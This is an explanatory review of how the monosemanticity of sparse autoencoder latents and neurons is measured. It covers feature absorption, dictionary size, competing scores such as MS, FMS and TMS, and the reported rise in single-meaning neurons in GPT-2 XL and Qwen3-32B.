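$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

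The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1. At that value, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the proof covers only one family of solutions under simple assumptions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb features. One of those assumptions, that **d**₂ can grow longer, makes little difference. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, and with that restriction the total activation on "short" still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

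Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small SAE on four invented features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever both occurred. If the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead, with an activation of 0.22 rather than 1. Whether that counts as a missed case depends on the activation threshold for firing.

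The decoder direction of the general latent stays exactly right throughout, so the cosine test described earlier would miss these gaps.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". For example, a latent for words starting with S becomes a latent for only the ones that have no latent of their own.

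### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe on the correct labels to find the direction in the activations that represents each letter, then took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to it.

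No SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did. In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent that fires on variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder was only about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

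Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Switching it off had no significant effect after the researchers removed the probe direction from it. So the model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, which had moved to a latent that an analyst would interpret as representing a single word.

To measure how often this happens, they first identified all the latents that seemed to share a letter between them, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase. They then took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent. A token counted as a case of absorption if one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is

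$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others for small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, and it varied widely between letters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the highest average rates in a sweep of this kind are about 0.35. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. It also works only in the model's first 18 layers, because by later layers the model has already moved information about the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

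A latent may miss cases because of absorption or because it represents something narrower than its description. The experiment with "short" distinguishes the two because it shows that the model uses the missing information and identifies the latent that carries it. Few concepts have labels as clear as those for first letters, so the same check is harder to run on a latent for deception or sarcasm.

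### Why the scores may not change

Suppose a sample of 20,000 tokens contains 1,000 that begin with S, and a latent fires on all of them and nothing else. In a larger dictionary, latents for particular words take over 300 of these tokens. The general latent now fires on 700:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{700}{700} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{700}{1000} = 0.7$$

Precision is the share of firings that fit the description, and recall is the share of matching tokens on which the latent fires. Any score that uses only activating texts stays the same, because they all still contain a word beginning with S.

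Adding random silent tokens barely helps, as with the month latent. Of the 19,300 tokens on which the latent is now silent, 300 (about 1.6%) begin with S. If a scorer follows the description "words beginning with S" perfectly, its balanced accuracy would drop only from 100% to about 99.2%. The F1 score over the whole sample drops much further, to 0.82, and the purity score described earlier to about 0.72.

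The word-specific latents would also score well. The average score for the larger dictionary could therefore rise while its general latents become less complete.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. The absorption rate was 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. Yet when GPT-4o mini described and scored 1,000 latents from each type, the scores were similar.

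### Is there a right level of detail?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set by merging similar features. On this view, the broad latent for base64 was a useful approximation, and the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems. The novel latents in larger dictionaries support the view that small dictionaries leave features out. The blue-square latents are evidence against the conjecture, since a larger dictionary can also combine features that the network keeps separate. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

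Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that researchers also need to get the number of active latents right. One experiment used 50 invented features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. An SAE with 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others together, and one with 5 mixed features in every latent.

SAEs mix features when too few latents are active because mixing lowers the training loss. For example, if "Harry Potter" rarely appears alongside "French poetry", the latent for French poetry may include a negative amount of Harry Potter, because this slightly improves the average reconstruction. With 5 latents active, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when too few latents are active,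 training moves even a perfect SAE away from the true features.

To find the right number without knowing the features, they propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

Here *h* is the number of latents. When latents contain parts of the same features, their directions become more alike and the measure rises. On synthetic data, the measure was lowest at 11 active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of active latents selected using the measure matched the number that gave the best sparse probing results. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

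This is good evidence that the number of active latents affects whether a latent has one meaning, but weaker evidence that one number is right for a whole language model. The invented data was built with a true number. In the first-letter test, rare letters such as Z did best with the fewest active latents, while others did best with 30 to 50. Increasing the number of active latents also reduced absorption in that test, but Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced agreement between training runs.

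Another view is that features come at several levels at once, so an SAE should learn those levels together. Matryoshka SAEs do this with their nested dictionaries. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\left\lVert \mathbf{x} - \left(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\mathbf{d}_i\right)\right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

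*M* is the set of dictionary sizes, and the last term helps revive dead latents. If a "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and a "short" latent comes later, the first dictionary can't use the later latent to supply the missing direction. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active on "short".

The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar benefit in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women. In a dictionary of 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the name. The drawbacks on Gemma were modest, with the Matryoshka SAE explaining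 70% of the variance instead of 72% and taking about 50% longer to train.

This is strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't have to lose general concepts. It doesn't show that the network itself has these nested levels, because the researchers chose the sizes. The loss also doesn't stop latents in the same block from absorbing one another. Later designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) and *C²R* also try to address hierarchy or absorption, so the problem isn't settled. Even on synthetic nested features, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 training runs fully recovered the features, despite near-perfect reconstruction.

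Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the best size depended on the dataset. In medical image segmentation, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations and preferred 16. The smallest dictionary produced broad, less interpretable latents, and the largest produced fragmented latents and many more dead ones.

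The purpose also affects how much splitting matters. An analyst studying capitalisation may want separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, while one studying spelling may prefer a single latent. Absorption is harder to justify, since few uses benefit from a latent that unexpectedly fails to activate on some words. Choosing by purpose is the easiest of these views to apply today, but it abandons the true-feature reading, because a latent can suit a task without matching any unit the network uses.

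### What a criterion has to fix

A criterion for monosemanticity should specify the dictionary size, because splitting changes both what the latents mean and what share of them pass. It should also specify the average number of active latents per token. "An SAE on Gemma 2 2B" could mean a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 100 active or one of 65,536 with 20 active, and the second is likely to have more absorption. If the claim is about particular latents, the criterion should also specify which trained SAE they come from, since training another with the same settings may not produce them.

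The criterion must then specify whether missed cases count against the latent. The "starts with S" latent passes a rule that requires precision of at least 0.9, but fails one that also requires recall of at least 0.8. A rule based on precision is reasonable if an analyst only needs to trust the latent when it fires. If the latent is meant to detect every instance of deception or bias, recall matters at least as much.

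Recall depends on the description, so the evaluator should settle the description before looking for missed cases. The digit latent for base64 has low recall if it is described as "base64 text", but may have high recall if it is described as "digits in base64 text". Narrowing the description is fair here because the result is a natural concept. But an evaluator could also raise the recall of the S latent to 1 by describing it as "words beginning with S" and listing every word it misses, such as "short", as an exception. To prevent this, the criterion could limit the number of exceptions or require the evaluator to test the description on words that were not used to write it.

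## Checking against measures of other kinds: labels, embeddings and effects on output

Most of the scores described so far need a person or a language model to judge a latent by reading its examples or a description of them. Other measures use labelled data, another model's embeddings, or the SAE's own activations instead. If all these measures track the same property, a latent that does well on one should usually do well on the others.

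### Four measures without a judge

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed the MonoSemanticity score (MS) for units in image models. A separate embedding model turns every image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

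$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here *a*ₙ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) report in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that the released code uses the version above. Under the printed formula, a unit that fired at full strength on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001, whereas the original paper reports scores of 0.9.

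MS treats a concept as a group of images that the embedding model places close together. Suppose a unit fires equally often on cats and cars, and the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them. Half the pairs contain a cat and a car, so the unit scores about 0.45, compared with 0.8 for a unit that fires only on cats. MS therefore penalises a unit whose meaning is joined by "or", unlike detection and fuzzing. But a unit for the colour blue would also score low if the embedding model placed blue birds, blue cars and blue flags far apart.

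People's judgments mostly match the monosemanticity score (MS) when two units' scores differ widely. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers pairs of image sets, each containing the images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The majority chose the set from the unit with the higher MS in 79% of 1,000 questions. This rate was 93.5% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

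The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) starts from labelled concepts. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, ask how well one latent isolates a concept such as toxic language. They find the latent that best predicts the label, remove it to see whether another can take its place, and let a decision tree use more latents to see whether they help. With one latent removed, the score for a concept is

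$$\text{FMS} = \alpha_0\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left[2(\alpha_0-\alpha_1) + 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\alpha_0)\right]$$

where α₀ is the accuracy of the best latent, α₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining one, and *c*ᵢ is the tree's accuracy at step *i* as it uses more latents. The researchers average this over concepts.

FMS measures whether one latent captures a concept, so a latent can score well even if it also represents other concepts. For example, if a latent fires on both toxic language and Korean text, but the test data contain no Korean, the second meaning doesn't lower its score. The score can also fall because of other latents in the dictionary. Suppose the best latent for a concept is 90% accurate, accuracy falls to 50% without it, and extra latents add 2 points on average. The score is 0.80. If the dictionary also contains a near-duplicate that is 88% accurate, removing the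 first latent lowers accuracy only to 88%, and the score drops to 0.46 even though the first latent is unchanged.

The bottom of the scale is also misleading, because a concept that no latent predicts still scores 0.25 when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This happens because the formula raises the score when extra latents don't improve prediction. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, an ordinary SAE averaged 0.27, and a guided SAE, which reserves certain latents for labelled concepts during training, averaged 0.52.

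Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also use labels, but they compare a unit's whole distribution of activations across classes. Their separability score is a normalised Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i\right)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on class *i*, *H* is entropy, and *k* is the number of classes. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On news articles with four topic labels, the average score was 0.366 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 0.650 for SAE latents in a dictionary of about 16,000, and 0.709 for those in a dictionary of about 65,000.

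A concept here is a class in the dataset, and a unit can separate classes without being specific to any of them. A unit whose activation was always 1 on sport, 2 on business, 3 on world news and 4 on technology would get a perfect score of 1, even though it fires on every article. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a unit with clearly distinct responses to several concepts may still count as monosemantic. They also give a score of 1 whenever all of a unit's activations come from one class. A rare latent that fires on a single sports article therefore scores 1, which may explain part of sparse latents' advantage over neurons.

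The newest of the four, from July 2026, uses neither labels nor an embedding model. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński describe each image by the set of latents that are active on it. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) for a latent is the average overlap between these sets, over pairs of images that activate the latent:

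$$\text{TMS}_k = \mathbb{E}_{n,m\in A_k}\left[\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m|+\alpha|B_n\setminus B_m|+\beta|B_m\setminus B_n|}\right]$$

*A*ₖ is the set of images on which latent *k* is active, and *B*ₙ is the set of latents active on image *n*. A latent counts as active when its activation exceeds its average in training. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes each term the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one.

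They reason that a latent for bird wings tends to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, so the images that activate it will share many latents. The score is therefore higher for concepts that usually appear in the same surroundings. Blue birds and blue cars may share little besides blue, so the latent for blue would again score low. TMS also depends on sparsity. If ten latents are active on each of two images and the images share only the latent under test, the overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active on each, the overlap is 1/127, or about 0.008.

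### Where researchers compared the measures

Filus and Pokuciński computed TMS and MS for the latents of 54 SAEs, 18 for each of three image models. The rank correlation between the two scores across the latents of each SAE ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. It exceeded 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs on DINOv3, a model trained only on images. For SAEs on CLIP, which learned from images and text together, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

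Part of the difference comes from the embedding model used to compute MS, which in each case was the model under study. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP's embedding and 0.07 in DINOv3's, so a unit whose activations were unrelated to image content would get about those scores. When the researchers scored the same latents with different embedding models, the scores were always highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. An MS value means little without the name of the embedding model and the score that an unrelated unit would get with it.

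Even with DINOv3, the two measures sometimes rank latents in opposite orders. The images that most strongly activated one latent showed islands and musical instruments, while those for another showed animals, textures, boats and food. Their TMS scores were 0.12 and 0.05, but their MS scores were both about 0.3, with the more mixed latent slightly higher.

For language, Paulo and Belrose compared several scores on the same 56 latents in their 2025 preprint. One was an embedding score similar in spirit to MS. It takes a text that activates the latent and one that doesn't, and tests whether each is closer, in a small model's embedding, to other texts of its own kind. The table gives its correlations, and those of the other automatic scores, with human accuracy on the intruder test, where people look for the text that doesn't activate the latent:

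| Score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model on the intruder test | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Embedding | 0.48 |

The 0.84 figure shows that a language model can stand in for a person on the same task. It doesn't show that different kinds of measure agree, because both judges took the same test. The other three figures compare different kinds of measure, and they show moderate agreement. With 56 latents, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.25 to 0.66, so the gap between the embedding score and detection is negligible.

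Paulo and Belrose plausibly attribute the embedding score's weakness to the small model, which represents the text as a whole and probably doesn't use the marks that show which token activated the latent. Two uses of the same word in very different passages would then look unrelated. The score was also close to chance for all but the strongest activations, which leaves little variation for another measure to correlate with.

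Label-based tests can also rank SAE designs differently from other kinds of test. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", which can mean the universe or a gap. An SAE does well if the word's most active latent is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs. SAEs with the older ReLU activation function had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the newer two were introduced to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with invented features, TopK recovered by far the most features. The two tests used different data and training, so neither result refutes the other, but a claim that one design is "more monosemantic"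 can depend on which test the researcher ran.

### How much comes from sparsity alone

Korznikov and colleagues showed on language models that SAEs with random parts can score close to trained ones. In November 2026, Benson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on MS, using models that turn satellite observations of each ten-metre square of land into a vector. They also used GeoMS, a geographic version of MS. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti and colleagues, 2026) had introduced GeoMS for location encoders, which are models that turn coordinates into vectors. GeoMS replaces the similarity between images with exp(−*d*/500 km), where *d* is the distance between the two places, so a unit scores high if it fires in places close together.

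The baseline was an SAE with a fixed random decoder and a trained encoder. The table gives average scores over latents, with the last column showing how much of the trained SAEs' advantage over a uniform unit the baseline already had:

| Satellite model and score | Uniform unit | Frozen decoder | Trained SAEs | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth, MS | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.463–0.472 | 83–87% |
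| AlphaEarth, GeoMS | 0.008 | 0.102 | 0.125–0.144 | 69–81% |
| Tessera, MS | 0.262 | 0.392 | 0.460–0.466 | 64–66% |
| Tessera, GeoMS | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.095–0.118 | 50–63% |

Every trained SAE beat all three frozen ones on every average, so the scores do reflect something that a trained decoder adds. But the original dimensions of the satellite vectors scored barely above the uniform unit, and most of the SAEs' advantage over them on AlphaEarth appeared even without a learned dictionary. This is probably because a sparse latent fires only on vectors that point in roughly its direction, and land with similar vectors tends to look alike and lie close together. As in the language-model experiments, the baseline's encoder could still learn coherent firing patterns, so its high score is little evidence about the decoder directions.

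The highest score of any single latent distinguished trained SAEs from frozen ones less reliably than the average score did. On several comparisons, the highest score in a trained SAE fell within the range of highest scores in the frozen SAEs. This matters for Pach and colleagues, whose main comparison reports the highest-scoring latent in each dictionary. That score was 1.00 at every layer in their largest BatchTopK dictionaries, but a latent that fired on only two near-identical photographs could also score 1.00. Benson and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only latents that are active on at least 20 samples.

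Their label-based measure gave a different result on the same kinds of SAE. It counts how many of 20 groups of land types, such as water or cropland, each latent can detect. A typical dimension of the original AlphaEarth vectors detected 12 groups, whereas 88% of the trained Matryoshka SAE's latents and 89% of the frozen SAE's detected at most one. Most of these latents detected no group at all, because even a latent that fires only within a group must fire on at least 30% of that group's pixels to count, and the average latent fired on only 1.6% of all pixels. A related total, which gives more credit to latents that detect fewer groups, was higher for a frozen SAE (167) than for a trained one (149). An evaluator could therefore report that training the decoder helped, made no difference or did harm, depending on the measure.

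### Whether interpretable SAEs are more useful

If monosemantic latents are worth having, they should make a model easier to control. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and usefulness with AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and read fluently (*F*). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

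$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any one rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so a latent that changes the topic as intended can still fail by making the text clumsy.

Ignoring ties, the weak Kendall correlation mentioned earlier (0.298) means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 latents and was slightly negative at 520 and 820, though with only 15 SAEs in each group, the negative values could be due to chance. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both scores.

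Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are simply bad for steering and hide the relation. They therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p^{\text{amplified}})-C_k(p^{\text{base}}),\qquad C_k(p)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \text{top }k}\log p_j$$

They ranked latents by the size of this change in either direction, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. These gains are much larger than those from an earlier selection method, though choosing the best subset by its steering result may exaggerate them.

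The paper reports a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection. It concludes that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. This doesn't follow, because the percentage gain doesn't measure how well an SAE steers after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the other. The result does show that a high interpretability score doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection.

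Two other interventions gave more favourable results, with qualifications. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents and deleted the latent most relevant to a class. Across the 18 SAEs for each image model, the drop in accuracy correlated with the average MS or TMS at 0.72 to 0.88. But these SAEs also differed in sparsity, and deleting one of ten active latents removes more information than deleting one of 64. When they deleted 32 latents from the CLIP SAEs, the correlation disappeared for both measures.

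Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving others intact. When they weakened each activation according to how strongly it indicated the concept, intervening on SAE latents worked better than intervening on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units off completely, latents worked better in only 19 of 40. A unit's usefulness for control depends heavily on the method of intervention, so no single usefulness test can validate a monosemanticity score. Steering success can also differ between concepts with similar scores. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* reports that an ordinary SAE had an FMS of 0.26 for toxicity and 0.28 for Shakespearean style, but steering succeeded 95% of the time for toxicity and 64% for Shakespearean style.

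### Scoring a latent by its effect

Steering tests usually take the target concept from a description of the texts that activate a latent. If the latent's effect is something else, steering will seem to fail even when the effect is clear and consistent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined how often the two sides differ. They took 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B and compared a description based on activating texts with one based on the tokens that the latent's direction promotes:

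- In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar.
- In 23% the output description was a broader version of the input one.
- In another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, like the latent for "war" in business competition.
- In 13% they had no clear relation.

The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both their input and output tests, so these latents are comparatively well described. The 13% are the clearest cases of latents that could pass as monosemantic under both the shared-concept and single-effect readings while having a different meaning under each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening in the model, so latents that were easier to predict from their inputs tended to have effects that were harder to predict.

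Output descriptions can cover latents that no input test can score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. In most cases, a start-of-text marker followed by one token was enough. A latent that fires on such a short prompt isn't strictly dead, but this gives little evidence of what the latent would mean in ordinary text.

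### Reading the disagreement

Low agreement can come from noise before it says anything about meaning. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of 0.178 for a single draw of the detection score on Pythia-160M. Even a perfect measure of the same property would correlate with that score at only about 0.42. Paulo and Belrose used more texts per latent, so their scores should be more reliable, but a correlation near 0.5 is still not enough to show that two measures measure different properties. Repeating each measurement would show how much noise lowers the correlation.

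Another possibility is that both measures work but use different definitions of "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains much of the apparent disagreement in the field this way, arguing that the usual criteria are related but that one unit can pass some and fail others. The latents with unrelated inputs and effects fit this explanation well. So does the contrast between FMS and MS, since splitting a concept between two latents can lower FMS without changing MS.

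Different readings of "monosemantic" can't explain every disagreement between measures, however. MS computed with CLIP and MS computed with DINOv3 are meant to measure the same property of the same latents, so when they differ, the difference comes from the embedding model. The separability score is also flawed under any reading, because it can give a score of 1 to a latent that fired only once.

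Agreement between measures needs the same scrutiny, because two measures can rise together for a reason unrelated to meaning. Sparsity is the obvious candidate, since it affects TMS directly, accounts for much of a frozen SAE's MS, and may partly explain the link between interpretability and steering. Two measures support each other far more if they still agree among SAEs of equal sparsity, and both score trained SAEs clearly above frozen ones, than if they agree only across a mixed collection of SAEs.

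## How the reported share of single-meaning neurons rose between 2023 and 2026

The choice of measure can change a verdict even when the network stays the same. In 2023, an OpenAI team that included Nick Cammarata could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model's weights have not changed since its release, so the rise must come from better tools, an easier test or some of each.

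### Two tests of one network

The 1.7% figure comes from the OpenAI study, in which roughly 5,200 of 307,200 neurons had a simulation score of at least 0.7. At a score of 0.7, the activations that GPT-4 predicted from a description of the neuron account for about half the variance in the real ones (0.7² = 0.49). Only about 1,700 neurons reached 0.8, so raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 removes about two thirds of the neurons counted as interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that started the dispute, Cammarata recalls that the 1.7% was the team's most generous measure.

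A neuron with one meaning could fail this test because GPT-4 missed the meaning in the few excerpts it saw, or because it named the meaning correctly but predicted the activation strengths badly. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that one pipeline could describe well, not the share with one meaning. It isn't a safe lower bound on the share with one meaning either, because a neuron with several meanings can also score above 0.7 if its description joins them with "or".

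The 2026 figures answer a different question:

| Network and year | Units judged | What a unit needs to pass | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A description that predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles (one sign of activation each) | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

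Sampling error explains almost none of the rise on GPT-2 XL, because with 500 neurons the 95% interval around 70% is about 66% to 74%. But thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which drew most of the attention, is not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different tests, units and networks, and Cammarata thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

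Better tools certainly account for some of the change. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of Base64 and some Bengali. The strings decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions because the earlier tool covered only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In both cases, the new tool revealed a fact about the inputs that a sceptic can check.

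Repeating the 2023 test on the 500 neurons, with new descriptions and the old scorer, would show how much better descriptions contributed to the rise. With the old descriptions, eight or nine of the 500 should score above 0.7. If the new descriptions raised that to 150, they would account for a rise from 1.7% to 30%. The other 40 percentage points would come from the change of question.

### How the Qwen figure depends on the counting rules

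In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Poles exist because many recent models compute a neuron's activation as a product:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

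Here **x** is the layer's input, and **g** and **u** are the neuron's two sets of weights. The first factor is a gate, which is near zero when **g**·**x** is strongly negative and grows when it is positive. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can fire strongly with either sign. Each sign is called a pole. The neuron adds *a***w** to the model's running total, where **w** is a fixed output vector.

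Counting poles separately makes a high share easier to reach. Suppose an audit covers both poles of every neuron and 10% of poles fail. Then 10% of neurons have a failing pole if the two poles of a neuron always fail together, and 20% do if they never fail together, so between 80% and 90% of neurons have two poles that pass. A neuron whose poles both pass still has two meanings if one pole stands for French and the other for arithmetic. Counting poles separately can't explain the 70% on GPT-2 XL, because that model's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons effectively have only one pole.

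The reported share also depends on how evaluators treat weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata regards these weak responses as related extensions of each neuron's main function. An evaluator who requires every firing to be about Trump would reject the first neuron, while one who looks only at strong firings would miss the weak responses. Cammarata also prefers to judge each neuron on its own range of activations, which gives strong firings more weight than using the same percentiles for every neuron.

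A third choice is whether to count related jobs as one. Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings". Under that rule, the 7% with two related jobs would also pass, raising the share to about 97%. Cammarata also reports that about 97% of neurons in some small samples studied more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when considering strong activations. This is a weaker property than having one job, because a mixture passes if there is a reason for it. A forecasting question with a 95% threshold would resolve no for "one main job" and yes for "not an arbitrary mixture".

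Cammarata warns in a note to the essay that the share changes with the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer and what the reader counts as one thing. Cammarata included a number because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. The essay treats the percentage as a rough guide and puts more weight on why several things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a working hypothesis, but nobody should use the 90% as a benchmark for other units without first setting the rules for counting.

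### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous case in the dispute is a single neuron, 4e:55, in Google's image model InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual account, which AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* repeats, is that cats and cars share no underlying feature as far as anyone can tell, and the neuron simply came to respond to both. Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that made the neuron a textbook example, later looked at the same grid of images again and saw within seconds that the cats' faces and the cars' fronts all had a V shape.

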